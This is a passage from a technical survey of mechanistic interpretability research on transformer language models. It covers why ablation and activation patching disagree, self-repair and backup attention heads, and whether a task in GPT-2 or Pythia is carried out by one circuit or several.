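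*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a scale that helps explain why removing one component can show almost no effect. The scale places the component's activations on two contrasting prompts at +1 and −1, with the midpoint at 0. If a neuron's activation is 2.41 on one question and 2.65 on another, zero ablation puts it about 21 units from the midpoint. The effect of such a large change is weak evidence of what the small difference in activation between the questions does.

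### Level and contrast

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives a simple formula that covers both errors. Suppose the sign of a score determines how a network treats its input, and a component adds ba to the score, where a is its activation and b is fixed. Patching in the activation a′ from another prompt changes the score by b(a′ − a), which depends on how much the activation differs between the prompts. Ablating the component changes the score by −ba, which depends on the activation on the current prompt alone. Neither change determines the other, and in the neurons from the capital questions, the activation was high but almost the same on both prompts.

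Patching can also have a larger effect than ablation. Suppose two components each add 1 to the score on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, and nothing else contributes, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching one component from A into B raises B's score by 1.5, to 0.5, which changes the decision. Removing one component from B raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. A component can therefore seem decisive under patching but unimportant under ablation, even when no other component compensates for its removal.

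The theory also covers ablations that remove everything that distinguishes the two prompts. Both prompts then get the same score, so if they should be treated differently, the network reliably gets one of them wrong. Khemais calls this conditional collapse. If the removed contributions are also equal and opposite on the two prompts, the shared score is the average of the original scores, and its sign shows which prompt the network will get wrong.

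Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up values. A marker showed whether to use a displayed token as is or decode it first. In one network, patching the output of a single MLP layer switched the answer 85% of the time, but ablating the weights behind that output left 57% of answers correct.

In another network, ablating one head caused decoding errors on 93% of inputs that needed no decoding. Ablating both the head and the MLP in the same layer almost eliminated these errors, but the network then failed to decode 98% of the inputs that did need decoding. The effect of ablating the head alone was therefore a poor guide to the effect of ablating both.

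The formula is exact only if removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. A head's output is part of the input to the MLP in the same layer, so removing the head usually changes what the MLP adds. In 39 tests, the theory's predictions were less accurate when such interactions were larger (rank correlation −0.83). A clean cut-off separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 tests, but it did not hold in the other 25, so Khemais withdrew the claim.

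A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), reports that patching and ablation also gave different results in all five examples from a pretrained language model. The gap ranged from 0.22 to 0.85, where 1 is the effect of a patch that fully restores the normal output. The theory doesn't predict how large these gaps should be, so the results show only that the two methods measure different things.

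### When a single removal gives the right answer

Removing one component measures its contribution correctly if the components' contributions add up, the measure changes with their sum, and the replacement value suits what the experiment is meant to test. To test what a component contributes to distinguishing Paris from Stockholm, the experiment should replace its value with one it has when the network processes similar questions.

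Removing one component at a time understates contributions when components can substitute for each other or when a threshold hides small changes. It can also overstate them, when components depend on each other. For example, if the output is the AND of two active components, removing either one changes it from 1 to 0, and so does removing both. The two single effects therefore add up to twice the effect of removing both.

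Comparing the sum of the single effects with the effect of removing the whole group takes only one extra ablation, and it shows which of these errors is larger overall. But the errors can offset each other. In a network with one AND and one OR of equal strength, the single effects add up to 2, and so does the effect of removing everything. The mistake about the capital neurons showed up only with values from other questions. This comparison would have missed it, because the neurons' effects added almost perfectly.

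## Do other components take over when one is removed?

Suppose a component contributes 1 to a margin of 60, and a researcher removes that component. If every other component produces the same output as before, the margin falls to 59. If it falls only to 59.7, later components must have changed their output and made up 0.7 of the loss. Researchers call this change self-repair.

Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because the answer is right in both. But we can compare the component's direct effect, which is 1, with the effect of removing it, which is 1 without self-repair and 0.3 with it. (An OR gate that loses one of its two inputs is different again, because the lost input had no direct effect to restore.)

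### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In indirect object identification, a model must name the person who receives something. For example, it should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. A model can do this by finding the name that appears twice and producing the other one. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of such prompts right in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

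*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced how the model does this with its attention heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to steer the next group, the name movers, away from both mentions of "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Negative name movers instead lower the logit of "Mary".

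The researchers also found backup name movers, which normally do little of the copying but do more when the name movers are disabled. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

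### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar response in a model with 7 billion parameters (*The Hydra Effect*). The model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. The logit usually fell by less than the direct effect. They had expected it to fall by at least as much, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and can also disrupt later layers.

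*The Hydra Effect* compared every later layer's contribution before and after ablating a layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

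These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variation. Almost all the compensation at that depth came from MLP layers, while attention layers contributed more after ablations in earlier layers.

A toy model in the paper shows why this comparison can be misleading. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. If f always equals −x, it cancels x, and y is 0 whether x is present or not. If f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is missing, it replaces x, and y is always u. In both networks, x has a direct effect of u on y, but removing x doesn't change y. A gap between the two measures could therefore come from a component that replaces x or from one that was already cancelling it.

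### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether repair also happens when researchers ablate a single head and the text is not a special task. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation with unrelated text brings that effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.8, the self-repair is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components have done worse without the head.

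Researchers ablated each attention head in turn in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training text. They also tested several other models. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the loss, but on average only partly. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so the correct token's logit was higher without the head. For one head in a smaller model, the direct effect was often large but barely predicted how the logit would change when the head was removed.

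Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is a manageable problem for researchers who only want to know which heads matter. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when repair hides part of their effect. Heads of borderline importance are easier to misjudge.

### Repair by rescaling

Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, with no attention or MLP layer after them. Only LayerNorm could respond to their removal. It divides the residual stream by a number S, proportional to the stream's length, before the model computes its logits.

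Let r be the stream and v the correct token's vector, so the logit is r·v/S. Ablation changes the head's output by Δh, which changes its direct effect by ΔD = Δh·v/S. It also changes the scale from S to S′. The new logit is

(r + Δh)·v/S′ = (S/S′)(logit + ΔD).

Subtracting the old logit and ΔD leaves

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)(logit + ΔD).

If the ablation shortens the stream, S/S′ is above 1, which increases the remaining logit. For a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

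How much the stream shrinks depends on the type of ablation. Suppose the head's output has length 5 and is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, which has length 12. The whole stream then has length 13, by Pythagoras' theorem. Zero ablation reduces this to 12, while resample ablation might insert another perpendicular output of length 5, which leaves the total length at 13. Resampling tends to shorten the stream only if the head's normal output points partly in the same direction as the rest, which is likely when many components promote the same token. Rushing and Nanda measured one head in a small Pythia model on the tokens where its direct effect was highest. S/S′ was above 1 on every token with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resampling.

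Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from small fixed offsets in some models. It therefore can't correct a wrong answer, because the same token still has the highest logit.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores about 30% of a removed head's direct effect, though they sometimes describe this figure as a share of self-repair. They used only the 2% of tokens where the direct effect was largest and capped each token's share at 100%. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling restores 30% on every token, or everything on three tokens in ten and nothing on the others. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as a rough indication that the mechanism matters.

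Other experiments attribute a smaller share of the recovery to rescaling. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Changes in heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.83 logits, leaving about 0.14 for rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues put rescaling's share at no more than 4.5% in a task about true and false statements. These studies removed different things and measured different outputs, so there is probably no single correct percentage.

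### Components that stop subtracting

Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7, so together they add 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, and the logit falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, self-repair is 0.7, even though no component has taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda found that neurons in the last MLP layer of several models partly make up for a removed attention head, and that a few neurons often account for much of this repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in this layer. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect. Which neurons responded depended on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of neurons also changed slightly, some reducing the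 loss and some adding to it, so counting only the most helpful ones can overstate the repair.

Attention heads can also make a word less likely. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression, in which a head attends to an earlier word that the model is about to repeat and lowers its logit. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", a copy-suppression head lowers the logit of "Mary" by less.

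Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general comes from fixed relationships like these. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and in each model one or two neurons supplied more than half of the verdict. They moved the activations of these core neurons in steps from their normal values towards those for the opposite verdict, and measured the contribution of later components at each step. The contribution of a backup that switches on after a failure would stay flat and then jump.

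Of the 81 later components, 68 changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those moved against the core neurons. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task also followed a line, and all seven worked against the signal from the name movers.

This is good evidence against a hidden switch, especially because the steps stayed within the neurons' normal range. However, the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so 52 out of 68 is weak evidence of how common such opponents are. A straight line also doesn't mean that every responding component normally subtracts. The backup name movers already had a positive direct effect before the ablation, and the fixed relationship there seems to be that active name movers reduce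 their effect.

### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in each model until they had removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation with some of the responding heads frozen at their normal output, so that these heads couldn't compensate.

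| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Share repaired | Fall with backup heads frozen | Fall with backup and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
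| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models repaired more than they had lost, so their margins rose slightly, while the two largest repaired about a third of the loss. This is partly because smaller models normally suppress the right name more strongly. Copy-suppression heads reduce the margin by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest model's margin can recover more when that suppression weakens.

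Backup heads still help in the largest model, where freezing them raises the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. But the changes across all its remaining heads, excluding suppression heads, add up to only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads respond in the wrong direction and cancel much of the help, though they haven't tested this. The 1-billion model had one selected backup head, and the largest had 34.

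These differences could matter when engineers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. When the researchers compressed the name-retrieving heads this way, the share of the heads' lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. The evidence comes from one task with fixed sentence patterns and one training run per model size, so it doesn't show that larger models repair less in general.

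### Finding backups that look idle

In an undamaged network, a perfect backup has no effect on the output while the main component works, just as one input to an OR gate has no effect when the other is on. It therefore looks the same as an idle component.

Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a chosen set of main components, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. They measure the effect by how much the model's output probabilities change, so the method doesn't require the right answer. A researcher does have to specify the main components. Testing the 141 heads left in GPT-2 small after removing the three name movers takes 284 evaluations on a set of prompts.

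They tested how well the ranking recovers the eight known backup heads. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| What the ranking uses | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removal in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method on the intact network | 0.815 |
| Effect of removal after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
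| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |

The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much harm their removal does. The researchers searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the harm done by removing them. When they removed these groups instead of the name movers, the score fell to 0.40. Rescaling didn't produce the original result either, since the score rose to 0.983 when they held rescaling fixed.

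They also removed the name movers while freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their normal output. Freezing these heads lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads. The top-ranked heads therefore account for much of the repair.

A separate test measures whether adding these heads makes a proposed circuit more complete. It removes the name movers from the full network and from the circuit running alone, then compares how far the margin falls in each. The difference between the two falls is the circuit's incompleteness. In the results table, this was 0.47 without the backups and 0.24 with the eight top-ranked heads, though the abstract gives 0.75 and 0.21. Adding random heads instead left it at 0.50. But ranking heads only by their effect after the removal did slightly better, at 0.18, so this test doesn't favour ranking them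 by growth.

Evidence from other tests and models is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests on GPT-2 small, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Heads chosen by growth completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

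### Transformers that predict tables

Self-repair may not be common to all transformers. Tabular foundation models are transformers that receive a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows. In 2026, Balef and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in such models. Predictions read from the following layers got worse and then recovered. This recovery resembles self-repair, but later layers could also produce it by adding the same output they add when no layer is skipped.

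A follow-up experiment ablated one layer at a time in four of these models and measured the direct and total effects on 15 classification datasets. Depending on the model, 0% to 11% of cases counted as repaired. In 16% to 78% of cases, the layer seemed redundant, meaning that removing it had little direct or total effect. So, at least in classification, many of these layers can be expendable without other layers compensating for their loss.

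### Songbirds after sudden and permanent damage

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares self-repair with a finding by Otchy and colleagues (2015) in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song gets worse and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive the region's output, so its effect on the song doesn't isolate what the region does.

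Zebra finches also recovered their songs after other kinds of disruption. In *The Song Must Go On*, researchers cut through a song area called HVC on both sides of the brain in five birds. The songs were stretched and distorted on the first day, but the birds corrected them within days. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were unrecognisable after ten days but later recovered, even though activity in HVC had only partly returned to normal. The recovery of a behaviour therefore doesn't show that the original mechanism has returned.

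Brain areas can also compensate for each other's loss. According to *Methods matter*, permanent damage to either of two areas that control eye movements causes only temporary problems, while damage to both causes lasting ones.

The comparison has limits because birds recover over days, as their brains change. An ablated language model keeps the same weights, and its later layers respond while it processes the same text. Retraining a model after pruning is the closest equivalent to the birds' recovery. Ablation is more like suddenly silencing part of a brain, because the later layers were not trained on the input they receive.

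### Why would a network repair damage it never meets?

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for other components to take over. It may still contribute in models that use it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues suggested that backup heads came from dropout, because training with dropout favors networks that have substitutes.

McGrath and colleagues point out that protection against ablation looks like a waste of parameters, since nobody ablates layers in normal use. They suggest that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that still work without it. They call this conjecture and offer no direct evidence for it.

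Rushing and Nanda discuss another possible explanation, called iterative inference, in which each layer may correct whatever error remains in the residual stream. A later head would then copy the name only if an earlier head hadn't already done so. In support of this, backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, and they do so on the name task when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads also contribute less when researchers add the heads' own output to their input, as if the task were already done. However, other components don't seem to compensate when researchers remove heads with basic functions, such as induction heads, so the idea probably applies to only some components.

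Components that subtract may exist for reasons unrelated to damage. Wang, Variengien and colleagues speculate that negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that in their four smaller models, the margin rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. Suppression might correct this overshoot. Suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together during training, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. If suppression does correct the overshoot, ablating the name movers leaves less to correct, and the reduced suppression looks like repair.

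Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. After finding the effect of rescaling, they warned that many cases might be side effects of activations that no real input could produce. They recommend either holding the rescaling fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which can reduce the norm of the residual stream by an unusual amount. Nobody has measured what share of self-repair is such an artefact.

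The unusual activations caused by removing a component are unlikely to explain all of the repair. The components that Ahmad and colleagues studied responded to changes within the core neurons' normal range. Gupta and colleagues also saw repair when they stored the weights of ten heads very coarsely but left the heads running. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. Later components respond to what earlier ones write even when no one is experimenting on the network, but there is little evidence that training shaped this response to protect the network from damage.

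## Does a behaviour have one circuit or many?

Suppose ten components each add 1 to a score, and a network gives the right answer whenever the score is at least 5. The smallest circuit that works then has five components, and any five will do, so a researcher looking for one could find any of 252. The five components left out of each circuit also form a working circuit, so the 252 circuits can be grouped into 126 pairs, where the two circuits in each pair share no components.

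All of these circuits come from a single mechanism, which adds up ten equal contributions. But if twenty researchers each found one of the circuits at random, the chance that even one component appeared in all twenty would be about 1 in 100,000. They might easily conclude that the network had twenty ways of doing the task.

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out its rivals. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this by training small networks on logical functions and listing every valid explanation. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), they found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The numbers grew dramatically with network size. Rival interpretations can survive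 because a task may not distinguish them. For inputs of 0 and 1, for example, AND, multiplication and taking the smaller number always give the same result.

### Two circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small for the task of naming who receives something. They counted an answer as right if the correct name got a higher probability than the other name, so guessing scores 50%. Each circuit was a subset of the model's roughly 32,500 connections between components, and they set all the other connections to zero.

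Their search gives each connection a probability of being kept and adjusts these probabilities to minimise

errors + λₛ × size + λ꜀ × success of the rest + λₒ × overlap.

The λs are fixed weights. The first two terms favour circuits that are accurate and small. The third favours circuits whose removal makes the rest of the network fail. The last term, which is new, penalises connections that an earlier circuit already uses.

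The search found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both 100% accurate. They share 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. The circuits for the naming task overlap more in components, at 64%, than in connections. But each circuit uses about 70% of all components, so two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%.

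Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits for the naming task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Only 11 connections appear in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 appear in at least one, but 20 random sets of the same size would almost never share even one connection. The 11 shared connections also score over 90% by themselves. An overlap percentage counts every connection equally, so it can understate how much of the circuits' accuracy comes from a small shared part.

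Such results have at least three possible interpretations. The model might contain several separate mechanisms for the task. It might have one mechanism spread over many connections, with each search picking out a different subset of them. Or the differences might be an artefact of the search and reveal little about the model.

If the first two circuits were separate mechanisms, the second should still work without the first. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's connections, along with about 30,000 others, but accuracy falls to 46%. This is evidence against two independent mechanisms, and suggests that both circuits depend on some of the 96 connections they share. However, the search favours circuits whose removal breaks the rest of the network, so it would tend to miss any independent pair.

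### Three connections on one path

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 shared connections for the smallest subset that still worked. They found three, which are 86.7% accurate without the rest of the model. The three connections form a single path from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and then to the output. The researchers then removed these connections from the otherwise intact model.

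| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input to first MLP layer | 99.9% |
| First MLP layer to head | 99.9% |
| Head to output | 99.8% |
| The last two | 31.6% |
| The first and last | 31.4% |
| The first two | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

These three connections are in series, so cutting one blocks the path as completely as cutting all three. The path therefore can't be what keeps accuracy near 100% after a single cut. Three parallel copies would produce the observed pattern if the model needed any two of them.

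A possible explanation is that the model has a detour around each connection. The first MLP layer also receives information about the input from the attention heads in its own layer. The middle layers read the first MLP layer's output and pass information on to the head. The last layers read the head's output and pass information on to the final logits. Each detour bypasses one connection and uses the other two, so cutting one connection leaves one detour open, and cutting any two closes all three. This explanation holds only if routes with more than one detour are too weak to help.

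The detours don't fully explain the damaged model's 31% accuracy. Losing information should leave accuracy near 50%, the level of guessing, but the model ranks the wrong name higher on most prompts. The main name-moving heads also don't depend on this head, and should still promote the right name. Zero ablation itself may cause some of the damage, and resample ablation would help to test this.

The three connections probably also work differently by themselves than they do in the full model. The small circuit includes the input that determines what the head copies, but not the inputs that determine where it attends, so the head must attend equally to every word. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it attends to "John" twice and "Mary" once. This head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. If it lowers the logit of "John"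 twice as much as that of "Mary", "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the logit of the correct answer. If this account is right, a circuit can get the right answer in isolation by a method that the full model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues argue that no part of the path is indispensable. Removing all three connections from the circuits they had found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches without the three connections found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when they split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names, searches without those connections found small circuits that worked well on each group. This is weak evidence about the original task, because splitting the prompts makes the task easier. The answer is always the first name in the text in one group and the second in the other,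 so a circuit could copy the name in that position without detecting which name appears twice.

### Why a margin leaves room for many circuits

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why different circuits can produce the same answers. Suppose the correct token's logit is 4 higher than the next highest. If a circuit changes every logit by less than 2, the correct token still has the highest logit. A circuit therefore doesn't have to reproduce the logits exactly, and many combinations of contributions may come close enough.

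We assume that each connection has a fixed effect on the logits for a given prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. We can divide the possible sums into cells of width δ. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits share a cell, so their logits differ by at most δ on every prompt. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given circuit, so a cell containing more than that number must contain two circuits that overlap little.

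For circuits with s connections, the number of cells is at most about

(2sB/δ + 1)^D,

where B is the largest effect of any single connection and D is the number of logits that have to match, counted over all prompts. The number of possible circuits grows very fast with the number of connections in the model, but the number of cells grows just as dramatically with D.

There are more than 10^2,000 ways to choose 1,158 of GPT-2's 32,500 connections. But if δ equals B, the formulas guarantee a pair with an overlap below 5% only when D is about 6 or less, which is far too small for a realistic set of prompts. Many more such pairs may exist, but counting alone doesn't show that they do.

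A more basic problem is that the theorem has to assume that circuits stay close to the full model's logits, which is much of what we would want it to prove. It needs this assumption because two circuits can agree with each other and both be wrong. The assumption of fixed effects is also doubtful, because it is most plausible for small changes, and these circuits leave out more than 95% of the connections. The theorem shows how a margin could allow many circuits, but the experiments are better evidence that GPT-2 has them.

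### How much variety comes from the search

Choosing between two names is a loose standard, because a circuit can pass while giving both names a tiny probability. Chen and colleagues tested a stricter standard with a different search method, Edge Pruning, on the naming task and on a task that involved completing documentation for Python functions. In some runs the circuit had to favour the right answer, and in others it had to match the full model's probabilities for every token.

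| Task | Circuit has to match | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average connections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Right answer | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Names | All probabilities | 0.340 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python | Right answer | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python | All probabilities | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

Part of the variety therefore comes from the loose standard. The stricter circuits are larger, but size explains very little of the increase in overlap, because two random circuits with 499 connections would overlap by less than 1%. The overlap is still only about a third, so the loose standard doesn't explain all of the variety.

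Without the penalty on overlap, two runs of the original search shared 18.5% of their connections instead of 4.1%. The runs with the penalty show that very different circuits exist, but they exaggerate how different the circuits found by two ordinary searches would be.

Trivial choices can also change the circuit a method finds. ACDC, a widely used method, tests connections one at a time. When Chen and colleagues varied only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer, 174 connections appeared in every circuit and 608 in at least one. That order has no meaning in the model, so these differences are not evidence of separate mechanisms.

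The clearest evidence that differences between circuits are an artefact of the method comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which studied six tasks in five models. It used two methods that estimate each component's importance from gradients or similar signals. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits one of the methods found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

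### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Different circuits can also do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this with a copying task in five Pythia models. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to produce D. They used four sets of words, grouped by frequency from rare to common, and a fifth set that mixed them. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each model, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

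Circuits from different bands differed considerably, which could mean that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. To test this, the researchers started with the connections shared by the circuits for all five sets. They then added the connections found in only one set's circuit and measured how much these improved accuracy on that set and on the others.

| Parameters | Overlap between bands | Gain on own set | Gain on other sets | Gain from random connections |
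|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 160 million | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 410 million | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.01 |

The connections that seemed specific to one set helped almost as much on the others. Repeated runs on the same band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three runs, but each circuit worked as well on the other runs' prompts as on its own.

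This favours a single mechanism that each search samples differently. The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. This test doesn't use the discovered circuits, so it avoids many of the problems with the search.

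The connections common to all five sets were not enough by themselves, and in the largest model they recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the gap. A sum of ten equal contributions might give a similar result. If five researchers each chose five of the ten components at random, an average of five components would appear in at least three of the circuits, but fewer than one would appear in all five. The parts could therefore be interchangeable even when the connections shared by most sets work well.

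Some connections in the Pythia models do seem special, though. In the ten-component sum, only about 6% of a circuit's components would also appear in four other random circuits. In the Pythia models, 27% to 74% of a circuit's connections appeared in all five sets. A disproportionate number of these shared connections involved heads that copy repeated sequences. The mechanism seems to combine a preferred core of connections with others that can partly replace one another.

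Evaluation can hide this because many researchers keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, not only the connections that the search selected. In the largest model, keeping them all raised the common core's accuracy from 0.12 to 0.97, so a very incomplete circuit seemed almost perfect.

A method that never finds separate mechanisms would also produce these results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether theirs could find them. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table relied on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for different rules. Connections specific to one rule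 did not help with the other.

The copying result is persuasive, but there is little reason for a model to copy rare and common words differently, so this task was likely to show a single mechanism. On a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, connections found in one frequency band gave 94–99% as much benefit on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that their results can't rule out several independent routes within a model. To test for these, researchers would have to ablate several circuits in the full model and see what still works.

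### When one task has several mechanisms

The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from tasks whose prompts differ in more important ways than word frequency. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, difficulty or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, then tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the one found for that variant by more than the estimated noise.

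Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. One-way transfer is hard to interpret because one mechanism might include the other, or one circuit might just be more complete. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits found on common words scored 72% on rarer ones, even though the other evidence suggested that both used the same mechanism.

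The seven pairs that failed in both directions are therefore the strongest cases. They came from the naming task and a task about remembering which object is in which box. However, the noise estimate came from resampling only the test prompts, so it didn't include how much a circuit would change if the search used different prompts. Some of the seven might work better if the search were repeated.

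The box task also suggests that the balance between mechanisms can change gradually with the target object's position, rather than switching completely at one position. In one model, a circuit for finding the first object recovered 93% of the normal margin on its own prompts, but only 27% when the model had to find the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth overlapped by 0.41. Rai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that found three interacting mechanisms for this kind of task.

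Researchers could easily miss separate mechanisms by looking for a single circuit. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for one circuit on a mixture of addition and box prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. The two tasks seem to use different mechanisms, since the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box prompts, on a scale where 0 is no better than removing every connection and 1 matches the full model. Yet the circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box prompts, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. So finding one faithful circuit, or many, isn't evidence of how many mechanisms there are.

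### Whole components and single neurons

The number of circuits also depends on the size of the parts. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani took the most important 10% of parts as that prompt's circuit. They then defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons.

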